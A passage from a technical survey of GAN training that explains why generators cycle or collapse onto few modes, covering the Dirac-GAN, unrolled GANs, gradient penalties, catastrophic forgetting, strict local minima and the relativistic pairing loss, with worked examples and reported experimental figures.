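The value function $V(D,G)$ can define two problems. In the min-max problem, $\min_G\max_D V$, the generator is fixed first and the discriminator is optimized against it. The 2014 proof shows that the only solution to this problem is a generator that matches the data. In the max-min problem, $\max_D\min_G V$, the discriminator is fixed first and the generator is optimized against it.

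*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* proves that the generator's best reply to a fixed discriminator puts all its output on the highest-scoring points, a result that the case for WGAN relied on. If one of eight clusters scores 0.51 and the other seven score 0.50, the best reply is to produce only the cluster that scores 0.51.

The exact solution to the max-min problem permits collapse but doesn't require it. If the discriminator's highest score is $M$, the value after the generator replies is at most $\log M+\log(1-M)$, which peaks at $-\log 4$ when $M=\tfrac12$. The discriminator, which moves first, therefore does best by outputting ½ everywhere on the data and no more than ½ elsewhere. If it outputs ½ everywhere, every generator reaches the same value, even one with entirely the wrong distribution.

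In practice, training updates both networks in small steps, either simultaneously or in turn, and nothing in the procedure favours min-max over max-min. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* attributes to Goodfellow the argument that this lack of preference is the cause of collapse.

### Mode hopping and unrolled GANs

On the ring of eight Gaussian clusters, Metz and colleagues saw the standard generator rotate from cluster to cluster without settling. In their explanation, the generator moves as much of its output as one update allows toward the point the discriminator scores highest, and the discriminator then lowers the score there. Another cluster now scores highest, and the generator moves on. Simple games such as matching pennies behave similarly under alternating gradient steps with a fixed learning rate. A recurrent network that drew MNIST digits column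 by column also cycled through a series of digit-like blobs.

The modified version that spread over all eight clusters is called an unrolled GAN. Before each generator update, a copy of the discriminator takes $K$ training steps, starting from the current weights $\theta_D^0=\theta_D$:

$$\theta_D^{k+1}=\theta_D^k+\eta\,\frac{\partial V(\theta_G,\theta_D^k)}{\partial\theta_D^k}$$

The generator then minimises $V(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)$, and the gradient has two terms:

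$$\frac{dV(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{d\theta_G}=\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_G}+\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

The first term treats the discriminator as fixed, as ordinary training does. The second describes how the discriminator would change in response to the generator's move. Including it reduces the generator's gain from piling samples onto one point, because the discriminator's next few steps would lower the score there. The real discriminator then takes one ordinary step from its original weights.

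The successful run on the ring used ten unrolled steps. Could the extra discriminator training alone have spread the output? Metz and colleagues checked by training the generator against the updated discriminator without the second term, and the full method worked better. On Stacked MNIST, the number of modes covered (out of 1,000) also rose with more steps:

| Size of discriminator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
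|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the generator | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| Half of the generator | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

The drop from 628 to 524 may be chance, since the first figure has a standard error of 141. But in the test with randomly coloured digits, one unrolled step also made the colours less faithful to the data at all three network sizes, while five steps improved them. Metz and colleagues suspect that a single step introduces new oscillations.

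They also tried a more ordinary convolutional GAN on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they searched for the noise vector whose output came closest to it. Of the four versions they compared, the one with ten unrolled steps gave the best match for 61% of images, and the standard GAN did so for under 1%. Samples from all four still looked about equally good.

On Stacked MNIST, unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small, and Metz and colleagues think it effectively gives the discriminator more capacity. If so, the experiments do not show that circling was the problem, because a stronger discriminator might have helped for other reasons.

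### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two numbers. In their "Dirac-GAN", all the data sit at the point 0 and the generator puts all its output at a point $\theta$. The discriminator is a straight line through the origin, $D(x)=\psi x$. In their sign convention, a high score marks a sample as generated. The generator lowers, and the discriminator raises, the value

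$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0)$$

For the original GAN loss, $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$, and for WGAN, $f(t)=t$. With very small learning rates, the updates become the differential equations that *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (2021) writes out:

$$\dot\theta=-f'(\psi\theta)\,\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=f'(\psi\theta)\,\theta$$

Both are zero only at $\theta=\psi=0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat. The squared distance from that point is $\theta^2+\psi^2$, and its rate of change is $-2f'\theta\psi+2f'\theta\psi=0$, so training moves the pair around a circle forever and never reaches the point. When $\theta$ reaches 0, its correct value, the discriminator is at its steepest and pushes the generator past it.

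The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of these two equations, describes motion close to the equilibrium:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-f'(0)\\f'(0)&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=\pm i\,f'(0)$$

The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the real parts are zero, so there is rotation and no decay.

Actual training takes steps of a finite size $h$, which makes matters worse. A simultaneous step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta-hf'\psi$ and $\psi$ with $\psi+hf'\theta$. Squaring and adding the two shows that, near equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance by

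$$\sqrt{1+h^2f'(0)^2}$$

For the original loss, $f'(0)=\tfrac12$. With a step size of $h=0.1$, a full lap takes about 126 steps and ends about 17% further out than it began. Halving $h$ roughly halves the growth per lap, but no positive step size removes it. If the networks take turns updating instead, the eigenvalues of the update have absolute value exactly 1 for moderate step sizes. In simulations, Mescheder and colleagues found that the pair stayed in a stable cycle with no sign of convergence.

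Other losses do little better. The ideal Wasserstein critic must switch from one extreme slope to the other as $\theta$ passes 0. A fixed number of critic steps cannot achieve this, and both WGAN and WGAN-GP fail to converge in this example. The non-saturating loss converges with infinitely small steps, but extremely slowly. The relativistic pairing loss, which scores each generated sample against a real one instead of alone, differs from the original loss only by a constant here, so *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* finds that it circles in the same way.

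### How a gradient penalty adds damping

In the Dirac-GAN, nothing pushes the discriminator to become flat when the generator is already right. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two penalties that do. R1 penalises the discriminator's slope at real samples, and R2 penalises it at generated ones:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big],\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

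Both penalties are zero only where the slope is zero, whereas the WGAN-GP penalty aims for a slope of 1. The Dirac-GAN's discriminator has slope $\psi$ everywhere, so R1 and R2 both reduce to $\gamma\psi^2/2$. The discriminator's equation gains a term, $\dot\psi=f'(\psi\theta)\theta-\gamma\psi$, and the squared distance now changes at the rate $-2\gamma\psi^2$. It shrinks whenever the discriminator is not flat. The eigenvalues become

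$$\lambda=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}$$

With the original loss and $\gamma=0.2$, each lap ends at about 28% of its starting distance from the equilibrium. At $\gamma=1$, the rotation disappears and the pair converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 0.5. Much stronger penalties slow training again. At $\gamma=10$, the slower of the two rates is only 0.025, because a nearly flat discriminator gives the generator only a small gradient.

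Mescheder and colleagues proved that, for general networks, training with R1 or R2 converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small enough. The proof covers data on thin surfaces, but it assumes that the generator can match the data exactly. They also trained GANs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels. Without a penalty, the generators quickly collapsed, while R1 made training stable.

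This is the most direct evidence that damping the cycle helps with collapse on real images. But R1 also changes the shape of the discriminator around real samples, so it may help even a generator that was never circling.

### What is proved near an equilibrium

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) had already proved a seemingly opposite result in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*. Under certain conditions, a GAN with the original loss and no penalty converges at an exponential rate once it is close to a good equilibrium. This was not obvious, because the usual guarantee for such games requires the value to be convex in the generator's weights. Even with linear networks on one-dimensional data, the value can be concave in those weights arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

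Their conditions explain the apparent conflict. The generator must match the data at the equilibrium, and its support must still equal the data's after a small change in its weights. The Dirac-GAN fails the second condition because any change in $\theta$ moves the generator's only point off the data. The loss must also be strictly concave in the discriminator's score. WGAN's loss is linear in that score, so it fails this condition, and Nagarajan and Kolter showed that WGAN training can cycle indefinitely near an equilibrium.

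The Dirac-GAN shows how both conditions work if Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ blurs the real and generated points. Mescheder and colleagues derived the new eigenvalues:

$$\lambda=f''(0)\sigma^2\pm\sqrt{f''(0)^2\sigma^4-f'(0)^2}$$

For the original loss, $f''(0)=-\tfrac14$, so the overlap itself produces damping at a rate of $\sigma^2/4$. WGAN has $f''(0)=0$, so there is no damping however much the distributions overlap. Damping from overlap is a second reason why Arjovsky and Bottou's remedy of adding noise might work.

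The damping is weak when clusters are narrow. At a variance of 0.02, typical of experiments on the ring, it removes only about 6% of the distance per lap. Simultaneous steps then converge only if $h$ is below 0.04, and this limit falls in proportion to the variance. Real images lie close to thin surfaces, so a GAN can meet the theorem's conditions and still need impractically small steps.

Nagarajan and Kolter proposed adding their own penalty to the generator's loss. It limits the gradient of the value function with respect to the discriminator's weights, and is closely related to unrolling by one step. The penalty makes WGANs locally stable too. Nagarajan and Kolter describe their evidence that it helps prevent mode collapse as preliminary.

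### Games without an equilibrium

These results assume that an equilibrium exists. If the generator can match the data, one always does, with a discriminator that gives every point the same score. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* that there may be none if the generator cannot match the data.

Their example uses data from a Gaussian centred on 0 with a standard deviation $\sigma$ greater than 1. The generator is linear, $G(z)=wz+u$ in one dimension, and a limit on its weights keeps the standard deviation of its output at 1 or less. Its best fit to the data is a Gaussian that is correctly centred but too narrow.

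For a WGAN, the ideal critic here is $|x|$, because the data extend further out than the generated samples on both sides. High scores again mark real samples. Against that critic, the correctly centred generator has an average score of 0.80, but moving its centre to 1 raises the average to 1.17. The generator therefore gains by leaving the best solution, and the critic then tilts to penalise the move. No pair of choices is stable, so there is no equilibrium. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved the same for the original GAN loss with an unrestricted discriminator. A WGAN does have an equilibrium if the limit forces the generator to be too wide instead of too narrow.

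They also looked for equilibria in practice. They trained three kinds of GAN (WGAN with weight clipping, WGAN-GP and a GAN with spectral normalisation) on MNIST and CelebA for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss. In all six cases the loss fell rapidly and the images lost their quality completely.

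So a GAN can produce good images without being at a Nash equilibrium, but the images stay good only if the discriminator keeps changing. This fits the order-of-moves argument, in which a generator goes wrong when the discriminator is fixed. However, the experiment recorded a loss of quality and did not measure variety. Farnia and Ozdaglar suggest aiming instead for a "proximal" equilibrium, in which the discriminator can respond to each of the generator's moves to a limited extent, much as it does in unrolling.

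### A discriminator that forgets

When a generator keeps returning to the same clusters, the discriminator is accepting samples it had previously learned to reject. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. A discriminator trains only on the generator's current output, so nothing preserves its ability to reject earlier output.

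To test this, they trained a GAN on MNIST and saved a set of 70,000 generated images at regular intervals. They then trained a single new discriminator on each set in turn. Each time it moved to the next set, its accuracy on the previous one dropped steeply. This shows that a discriminator can forget, but the test exaggerates the effect because the discriminator trained to convergence on each set, whereas real GAN training alternates much faster.

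They next used elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to help the discriminator retain what it had learned from past samples. EWC estimates how important each weight was for rejecting those samples and penalises changes to the important weights. On the ring of eight clusters, they measured the inception score, which rises with both quality and variety and is about 7.87 for the real data. Over ten runs, the standard GAN averaged 2.84 and the best version with EWC alone averaged 7.67.

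Their comparisons suggest that memory is only part of the reason. A plain penalty on large weights, which uses no information from earlier training, raised the score to 5.97, and spectral normalisation raised it to 6.76. On CIFAR-10, EWC improved the FID of a basic convolutional GAN from 41.4 to 34.8, but improved WGAN-GP's only from 30.2 to 29.7.

Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, studied how forgetting affects the discriminator's scores. On the ring, the collapsed generator's samples sat close together, and the discriminator gave higher scores to points further from them, whether or not there were data there. Almost all the samples therefore moved in the same direction and stayed together. By step 3,500, the discriminator classified the generator's samples from step 3,000 as real.

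This connects forgetting to the Dirac-GAN, whose discriminator is a straight line. If the line gives points to the right of 0 a "generated" score, it must give points to the left an even more "real" score than the data at 0. Thanh-Tung and Tran replaced the line with a small network that could represent a peak at 0, but it still learned a one-way slope because it saw only one generated point at a time. When they added one old generated point from the other side, the discriminator formed a peak at 0 and the oscillation almost stopped.

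They explain R1 similarly. It flattens the discriminator at real samples, which makes those samples peaks in the score, and these peaks remain useful wherever the generator goes next. Momentum in the optimiser also helped on the ring because it carries over information from earlier steps, though Arjovsky and colleagues had found that momentum could destabilise a WGAN critic. How severe the forgetting was also depended on the network and data. A convolutional GAN largely avoided it on faces but not on CIFAR-10.

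### An exactly solvable model

Most of the mathematics above concerns either two parameters or a small neighbourhood of an equilibrium. Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Effective Covariance Dynamics in Solvable High-Dimensional GANs*, analysed a simplified GAN whose entire training they could calculate. The data are a combination of a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional space, plus noise of variance $\eta$. The linear generator has to find these directions. The discriminator scores a sample by how much of it lies along the discriminator's own directions. As the number of dimensions grows, the random course of training approaches the solution of a fixed set of differential equations.

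Suppose the generator's noise and the strengths of its directions match those of the data. Let $\tau$ be the discriminator's learning rate, $\tilde\tau$ the generator's (the smaller of the two) and $\lambda_i$ the strength of direction $i$, meaning its variance in the data. The GAN can learn all the directions from a small start, and stay at the solution, if each satisfies

$$\tau\eta^2<\lambda_i<\frac{2\tau^2\eta^2}{\tilde\tau}$$

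If every direction is below the lower limit, training stays stuck in a state where the generator has learned nothing. If even one direction is above the upper limit, the correct solution is unstable. In one test, with $\tau=0.5$, $\eta=1$ and a strongest direction of 10.8, the formula predicts that training fails once $\tilde\tau$ exceeds about 0.046, and simulations failed at about that value.

Correlations between directions can make weak ones learnable. If the lower limit is 0.5, two directions of strength 0.4 are too weak to learn. A shared component of strength 0.2 raises their common direction to 0.6, so learning starts there. The direction at right angles to it stays at 0.4 and is not learned.

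In the model, a GAN can also lose variety without circling, when noise hides a weak direction from the start. The model also predicts that a slower generator widens the range of strengths at which a direction can be learned. But Mescheder and colleagues found that giving the two networks different learning rates did not help in the Dirac-GAN, so whether slowing the generator helps depends on the setting.

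However, a "mode" in this model is a direction of variation, not a cluster. The discriminator responds only to average squares and products of the coordinates. These are the same whether the generator produces all eight clusters of the ring or only every second one, so the discriminator could not detect that half were missing. The model therefore applies more to lost variation within a distribution than to missing clusters.

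### Cycling is not the same as collapse

The Dirac-GAN is a good model of failure to converge but a poor one of mode collapse. Its data have one mode, at a single point, and its generator always produces exactly one point, so its output has as much variety as the data however long training circles. The circling shows a generator whose output is in the wrong place, which is a different fault from producing too little variety.

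In a two-mode version, circling does turn into mode hopping. Half of the data is at 0 and half at 10, and the generator puts a share $\tfrac12+\theta$ of its samples at 10 and the rest at 0. The discriminator gives a score of $\psi$ at 10 and $-\psi$ at 0, with high scores marking generated samples. Under the Wasserstein loss, the value is $2\theta\psi$, which produces the same circles as before, except that $\theta$ now measures the balance between modes. Simultaneous steps spiral outward until the output alternates between being all at 10 and all at 0.

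Under the original loss, though, the eigenvalues for this example are about $-0.25\pm0.97i$, so the damping is strong and the generator soon settles at an even split. Yet the standard GAN on the ring never settled. One likely reason is that a real generator cannot transfer probability directly from one cluster to another. It has to move samples across the gap, and the arrows that Thanh-Tung and Tran plotted on the ring show nearly all the samples being pushed to move together.

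The convergence theorems also do not cover the part of training in which collapse usually matters. They apply to a generator that already nearly matches the data, but a new generator is far from the data, and so is one that has dropped several modes. Nagarajan and Kolter noted that their conditions do not rule out bad equilibria elsewhere. The guarantees for R1 and R2 are also local, so they cannot explain why R1 prevented collapse in GANs that started from random weights.

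Generators can also collapse without the discriminator forgetting anything. Thanh-Tung and Tran trained a GAN on MNIST with a gradient penalty that keeps real samples at peaks of the discriminator's score. When the penalty was weak, the peaks were so narrow that most generated samples lay in the flat regions between them, and the output showed mild mode collapse. They also cite earlier work in which a GAN with separate learning rates for the two networks stopped circling but converged to a collapsed generator.

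## The view that collapsed states are local optima

A GAN can stop circling and still end up with a collapsed generator. One explanation is that some collapsed states are local optima, where every small change makes the generator's loss worse even though a much better solution exists further away. The 2014 proof does not rule this out. The loss it analyses is convex in the generator's probabilities, so adjusting those probabilities directly could not get stuck at a local minimum worse than the lowest point. But training moves samples instead, and convexity in the probabilities does not give the same guarantee for moving samples.

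### Probabilities and positions

For a fixed discriminator $D$, the generator affects the value function only through the average of $\log(1-D(y))$ over its samples $y$. This average is linear in the probabilities the generator assigns to samples, however irregular $D$ is. The optimal discriminator for each generator distribution gives the maximum of these linear functions, which is always convex.

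Changing the generator's weights moves its samples, and $\log(1-D(y))$ can rise and fall many times as a sample $y$ moves. The loss therefore need not be convex in the samples' positions or in the weights. Suppose again that half of the data are at 0 and half at 10, and that the generator puts all its output at 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.216, and it would be zero if half of the output were at 10. Shifting probability directly from 0 to 10 lowers the divergence to 0.034 at the halfway point, when a quarter of the output is at 10. Gradually moving half of the samples from 0 to 10 instead raises it to 0.347 at the halfway point, when those samples are at 5.

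Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, argue that this difference matters most between modes. Samples within one mode lie close together, so small movements can approximate almost any change in the density there, but shifting density to a distant mode requires a whole group of samples to cross the gap.

### Local equilibria and DRAGAN

*Coulomb GANs* (2017) describes how a GAN could get stuck. In its example, the data form two distant regions of equal weight, and the generator reproduces only the first. The optimal discriminator outputs ⅓ everywhere on the first region and 1 on the second. Because it has no slope at any generated sample, no small change helps the generator. The discriminator is already optimal, so the pair is at a local Nash equilibrium.

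Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, proposed that mode collapse is caused by local equilibria, where neither network can gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by changing its weights by a distance of up to $\eta$. They objected to explanations based on a divergence, because a GAN minimises one only if its discriminator is optimal at every step. They instead analysed training as a repeated game in which each network adjusts to the other's latest move. If the game's value were convex in the generator's weights and concave in the discriminator's, the average of each network's weights over training would approach an equilibrium, even with an imperfect discriminator. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and their training may cycle or approach a local equilibrium.

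For evidence, they trained a small GAN on MNIST, with one hidden layer in each network. When the inception score fell suddenly, the discriminator's slope near real images rose suddenly. They reasoned that a steep peak around a real point encourages the generator to map many noise vectors to it. Their remedy, DRAGAN, adds a penalty on the slope near real data:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}},\,\delta\sim N(0,cI)}\Big[\big(\|\nabla D(x+\delta)\|-k\big)^2\Big]$$

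Here $\delta$ is random noise added to a real sample, $\lambda$ is usually about 10, and $k$ is usually 1. The penalty has the same form as WGAN-GP's but applies only near real data.

Kodali and colleagues then drew 100 random pairs of architectures, many of them badly matched, and trained each pair on CIFAR-10. The mean final inception score was 2.91 for the standard GAN, 3.49 for WGAN-GP and 3.70 for DRAGAN. If the runs are treated as independent, DRAGAN's lead over the standard GAN is about three and a half times its standard error, but its lead over WGAN-GP is no larger than its standard error. On the DCGAN architecture, which was designed for ordinary GAN training, the standard GAN scored 6.99, slightly above DRAGAN's 6.90, with equal numbers of discriminator updates.

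These results are good evidence that limiting the slope near real data makes training less fragile. They are weaker evidence that collapsed GANs are at local equilibria, since the Lipschitz and damping accounts also predict that a slope penalty should help. Some of the collapses on MNIST were temporary. Kodali and colleagues suggest that randomness in training can carry a GAN out of a bad equilibrium, but a GAN that was cycling would also recover. They did not test whether the collapsed networks were at an equilibrium.

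### Two data points and four states

Sun and colleagues supplied the mathematics that the proposal lacked. They took $n$ data points $x_i$ and $n$ generated points $y_i$, and let the discriminator be any continuous function:

$$\phi(Y)=\sup_D\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\log D(x_i)+\log(1-D(y_i))\big]$$

This equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus $\ln 2$, so it ranges from −0.693, for a perfect match, to 0. The generator is trained to lower it.

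Take $n=2$, with data at 0 and 10. The discriminator can choose its output at each location separately. A location with $a$ real and $b$ generated points contributes the maximum of $a\log D+b\log(1-D)$, divided by 4, and the maximum is at $D=a/(a+b)$:

- A point alone contributes 0, because the discriminator can classify it with certainty.
- One real and one generated point give $D=\tfrac12$ and contribute $\tfrac14(2\log\tfrac12)=-0.347$.
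- One real and two generated points give $D=\tfrac13$ and contribute $\tfrac14(\log\tfrac13+2\log\tfrac23)=-0.477$.

Adding up the locations gives the loss in each state:

| State | Example of generated points | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both data points matched | 0 and 10 | −0.693 |
| Collapsed onto one data point | 0 and 0 | −0.477 |
| One matched, one astray | 0 and 5 | −0.347 |
| Neither matched | 3 and 5 | 0 |

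To get from the collapsed state to a perfect match, one generated point has to move from 0 to 10. The loss rises from −0.477 to −0.347 as soon as the point leaves 0, stays there until the point reaches 10, and then falls to −0.693. If both points leave 0, the loss rises to 0. Every small move therefore raises the loss, which makes the collapsed state a strict local minimum.

The generator's loss rises when a generated point moves away from the real one, because the discriminator can then reject that point with certainty. While both generated points sit on the real point, the discriminator cannot reject them without also rejecting the real point.

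### How many bad minima there are

The same calculation works for any number of distinct data points and for a wide class of losses, which Sun and colleagues call separable because they score real and generated samples in separate terms:

$$g(Y)=\frac{1}{2n}\sup_f\sum_{i=1}^n\big[h_1(f(x_i))+h_2(-f(y_i))\big]$$

For the original loss, $h_1(t)=h_2(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$. Let $\xi(m)=\sup_t[h_1(t)+m\,h_2(-t)]$, which is the contribution of a data point with $m$ generated points on it, before dividing by $2n$. The theorem assumes that $h_1$ and $h_2$ both have a supremum of 0 and that

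$$\xi(m)<\xi(m-1)\ \text{ for } 1\le m\le n,\qquad \xi(m)>m\,\xi(1)\ \text{ for } 2\le m\le n$$

For the original loss, $\xi$ takes the values 0, −1.386, −1.910 and −2.249 for $m$ from 0 to 3. Each extra generated point on the same data point lowers the loss, but by less than the one before. Removing a point therefore always raises the loss, so any arrangement with all the generated points on data points is a strict local minimum. The loss is lowest when the points are spread out, one to each data point, because the reductions shrink as points accumulate.

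There are $n^n$ ways to place $n$ generated points on $n$ data points, and $n!$ of them use every data point once. The remaining $n^n-n!$ are strict local minima with at least one data point missing:

| $n$ | All placements, $n^n$ | Perfect matches, $n!$ | Bad local minima | Different sets of outputs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 | 3,005 | 125 |

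The last column is smaller because many placements differ only in which noise vector produces which output. The theorem also covers the hinge and least-squares losses, two common alternatives to the original GAN loss.

Sun and colleagues extended the result from free points to network weights by assuming that the discriminator can take any values at the points involved. They also assumed that the generator can produce any arrangement of outputs, and that a continuous change in its weights can produce any continuous movement of those outputs. Sufficiently wide networks can meet these conditions.

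The assumption of an optimal discriminator is harder to accept. Kodali and colleagues had objected to it in other theories, and here it makes the minima infinitely narrow. A generated point 0.001 away from a data point has the same loss as one that is 5 away, so gradient descent does not move it closer. The theorem shows that the loss would have to rise for a generator to leave a collapsed state, but it does not explain how the generator reached that state.

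### Smoother discriminators

A smoother discriminator gives the minima some width but also moves them. In *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators*, Becker, Pandit and colleagues (2022) studied a discriminator whose score is a sum of smooth bumps of width $\sigma$, positive around real points and negative around generated ones. They assumed the data points are much further apart than $\sigma$.

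In this model, exact collapse is unstable because generated points on the same data point push each other away if their total weight exceeds that of the data point. With equal numbers of real and generated points, all of equal weight, the only stable arrangement that puts every generated point exactly on the data is the perfect match. Under Sun and colleagues' theorem, all the other arrangements of this kind are strict local minima too, so whether exact collapse is a local optimum depends on the discriminator.

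Approximate collapse can still be stable. Becker and colleagues proved that several generated points can settle around one data point, at distances proportional to $\sigma$, if there are not too many of them for the dimension of the space. For example, two generated points on a line, each with the same weight as the data point, balance at $0.68\sigma$ on either side of it. The bumps around other data points are too far away to attract the generated points. If $\sigma$ is small, the result looks like ordinary mode collapse.

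They also ran simulations with four data points on a circle of radius 1. With bumps of width 0.6, two generated points settled next to the same data point. With much narrower bumps, some generated points drifted away from the data, and with very wide ones the points oscillated, much as in the Dirac-GAN. At least in this model, the discriminator's smoothness determines whether training gets stuck or oscillates.

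### The relativistic pairing loss

Sun and colleagues blame the barrier on the way a separable loss judges all generated samples against a single decision boundary. The samples cross the boundary near one data point, the discriminator moves the boundary back, and the process can repeat without any sample leaving that neighbourhood. They proposed to compare each generated sample with its own real partner, and later found that Jolicoeur-Martineau had already introduced the same loss:

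$$\phi_R(Y)=\sup_f\,\frac1n\sum_{i}\log S\big(f(x_i)-f(y_i)\big),\qquad S(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

High scores indicate real samples. Each term is the log-probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct choice of which sample in a pair is real.

In the two-point example, $y_1$ is paired with the data point at 0 and $y_2$ with the one at 10, and both generated points start at 0. The discriminator cannot separate the first pair, so that term is $\log\tfrac12$. It can separate the second pair completely, so that term is 0. The loss is the average of the two, −0.347. There is no barrier, because the loss stays at this value as $y_2$ moves toward 10 and falls to −0.693 when $y_2$ arrives.

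The general theorem replaces $\log S$ with any concave function $h$ that has a supremum of 0 and $h(0)<0$. If the data points are distinct, the generated points can then move continuously from any arrangement to a perfect match without the loss ever rising. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* adopts the pairing loss for this reason.

In the proof, an arrow runs from each data point to the location of its generated partner. The value of the logarithmic loss is $-\ln 2/n$ times the number of data points that lie on closed loops of arrows. In the collapsed state, the arrow from 0 leads back to 0, which is a loop of one, and the arrow from 10 leads to 0, so 10 is not on a loop. Moving $y_2$ preserves the loop, so $y_2$ can leave 0 without raising the loss. Moving $y_1$ breaks the loop, and the loss rises to 0 and stays there until $y_1$ reaches 10.

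Real training draws new noise at every step and pairs the results with real samples at random, so the pairs are not fixed. Averaging the pairing loss over all four possible pairs in the example brings the barrier back. The loss is then −0.347 at collapse, rises to −0.173 while either point is between 0 and 10, and falls to −0.693 at a perfect match. Sun and colleagues acknowledge a gap between their fixed points and practical training, and this example suggests that the gap is important.

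### The Wasserstein distance on the same path

If one generated point stays at 0 and the other is at $t$, the cheapest transport plan moves half of the mass a distance of $10-t$. The exact Wasserstein distance is $(10-t)/2$, which falls steadily along the whole path:

| Position of the moving point | Original loss | Pairing loss, fixed pairs | Pairing loss, all pairs | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
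| 0 | −0.477 | −0.347 | −0.347 | 5 |
| 2 | −0.347 | −0.347 | −0.173 | 4 |
| 5 | −0.347 | −0.347 | −0.173 | 2.5 |
| 9 | −0.347 | −0.347 | −0.173 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |

The two pairing columns assume that the moving point is $y_2$. Only the Wasserstein distance gives the generator a direction to move in at every position.

Sun and colleagues left the loss landscape of WGAN open because their method needs a simple formula for the loss. WGAN has none, since the limit on the critic's slope makes the loss the solution of an optimisation problem. If the distance is computed exactly and the generated points can move freely, there is a simple argument that there are no bad local minima. The optimal transport plan between two sets of $n$ equally weighted points pairs them one to one, and if every generated point moves the same fraction of the way straight toward its partner,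 the distance falls by that fraction. This does not settle the question for a real WGAN, which has a partly trained critic and a generator that cannot always move its samples independently.

### Do real networks get stuck?

To see whether the predicted state appears in practice, Sun and colleagues trained small networks on 100 points in two clusters, at 0 and 4, using the non-saturating versions of the standard and pairing losses. With the standard loss, the generated points gathered near 0, and the discriminator's loss approached 0.48, the value for the collapsed state with its sign reversed. At step 2,800, the discriminator's output was about ⅓ at 0 and about 1 at 4, as the theory predicts. With the pairing loss, the GAN passed through the collapsed state briefly and escaped after about 800 steps, roughly three times as fast as with the standard loss.

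The match with three predicted numbers is strong evidence that the GAN reached this state, but it doesn't show that a barrier kept it there. An optimal discriminator is flat around the generated samples in the collapsed state, so a vanishing gradient alone would also make the generator slow to leave. With some other training settings, the loss did not reach 0.48.

Wider networks escaped faster with both losses. With the hidden layers cut from 10 units to 5 in the discriminator and from 5 to 3 in the generator, the standard GAN failed to find the second cluster within 5,000 steps in two of five runs. The pairing GAN found it in all five, though a difference this small could easily be chance.

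They also made the clusters unequal, with two thirds of the data in one. The standard GAN collapsed onto the larger cluster with a loss of −0.561, again the predicted value, while the pairing GAN reproduced the correct proportions. Sun and colleagues had expected this because the collapsed loss is further below 0 than with equal clusters, where it is −0.477. However, the loss doesn't have to rise to 0 for the generator to escape. If only the surplus points leave the larger cluster, the loss rises to −0.462, an increase of 0.10, compared with 0.13 for equal clusters. The result supports the pairing loss, but the depth of the minimum may not be why the standard GAN collapsed.

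On CIFAR-10, the advantage of pairing was largest in narrow networks. These are the FIDs for residual networks with spectral normalisation, averaged over at least three runs:

| Channels per layer | Standard loss | Pairing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 20.06 ± 0.18 | 19.79 ± 0.57 |
| Half | 23.36 ± 0.46 | 21.63 ± 0.51 |
| Quarter | 44.39 ± 4.38 | 31.40 ± 0.78 |

At full width, the difference is within the variation between runs. On STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images, the gap in these networks was about 1.5 FID points at both full and quarter width, so it does not always grow as networks shrink. Even the large FID gap on CIFAR-10 does not show that the narrow standard GAN was missing modes.

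The clearest failures come from narrow networks, which is awkward for the theorem because it assumes flexible ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that extra width, long training, a good starting point and careful tuning all help the optimizer escape bad minima. They also note that gradient descent may not follow a descending path even where one exists.

*WGAN with an Infinitely Wide Generator Has No Spurious Stationary Points* (No et al., 2021) gives a more direct argument for width. Its variant of WGAN penalises large discriminator weights instead of limiting the slope. Both networks have one hidden layer with fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. If the generator is infinitely wide, then under mild conditions every point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. In plots of the loss for data from two Gaussian clusters, a generator with two hidden units had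 several bad local minima and one with ten had none. Gradients still nearly vanished in some of the experiments.

Even a global minimum in this setting does not guarantee full variety. The loss that No and colleagues analyse is

$$J(\theta)=\tfrac12\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\Psi(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\Psi(G_\theta(z))]\big\|^2$$

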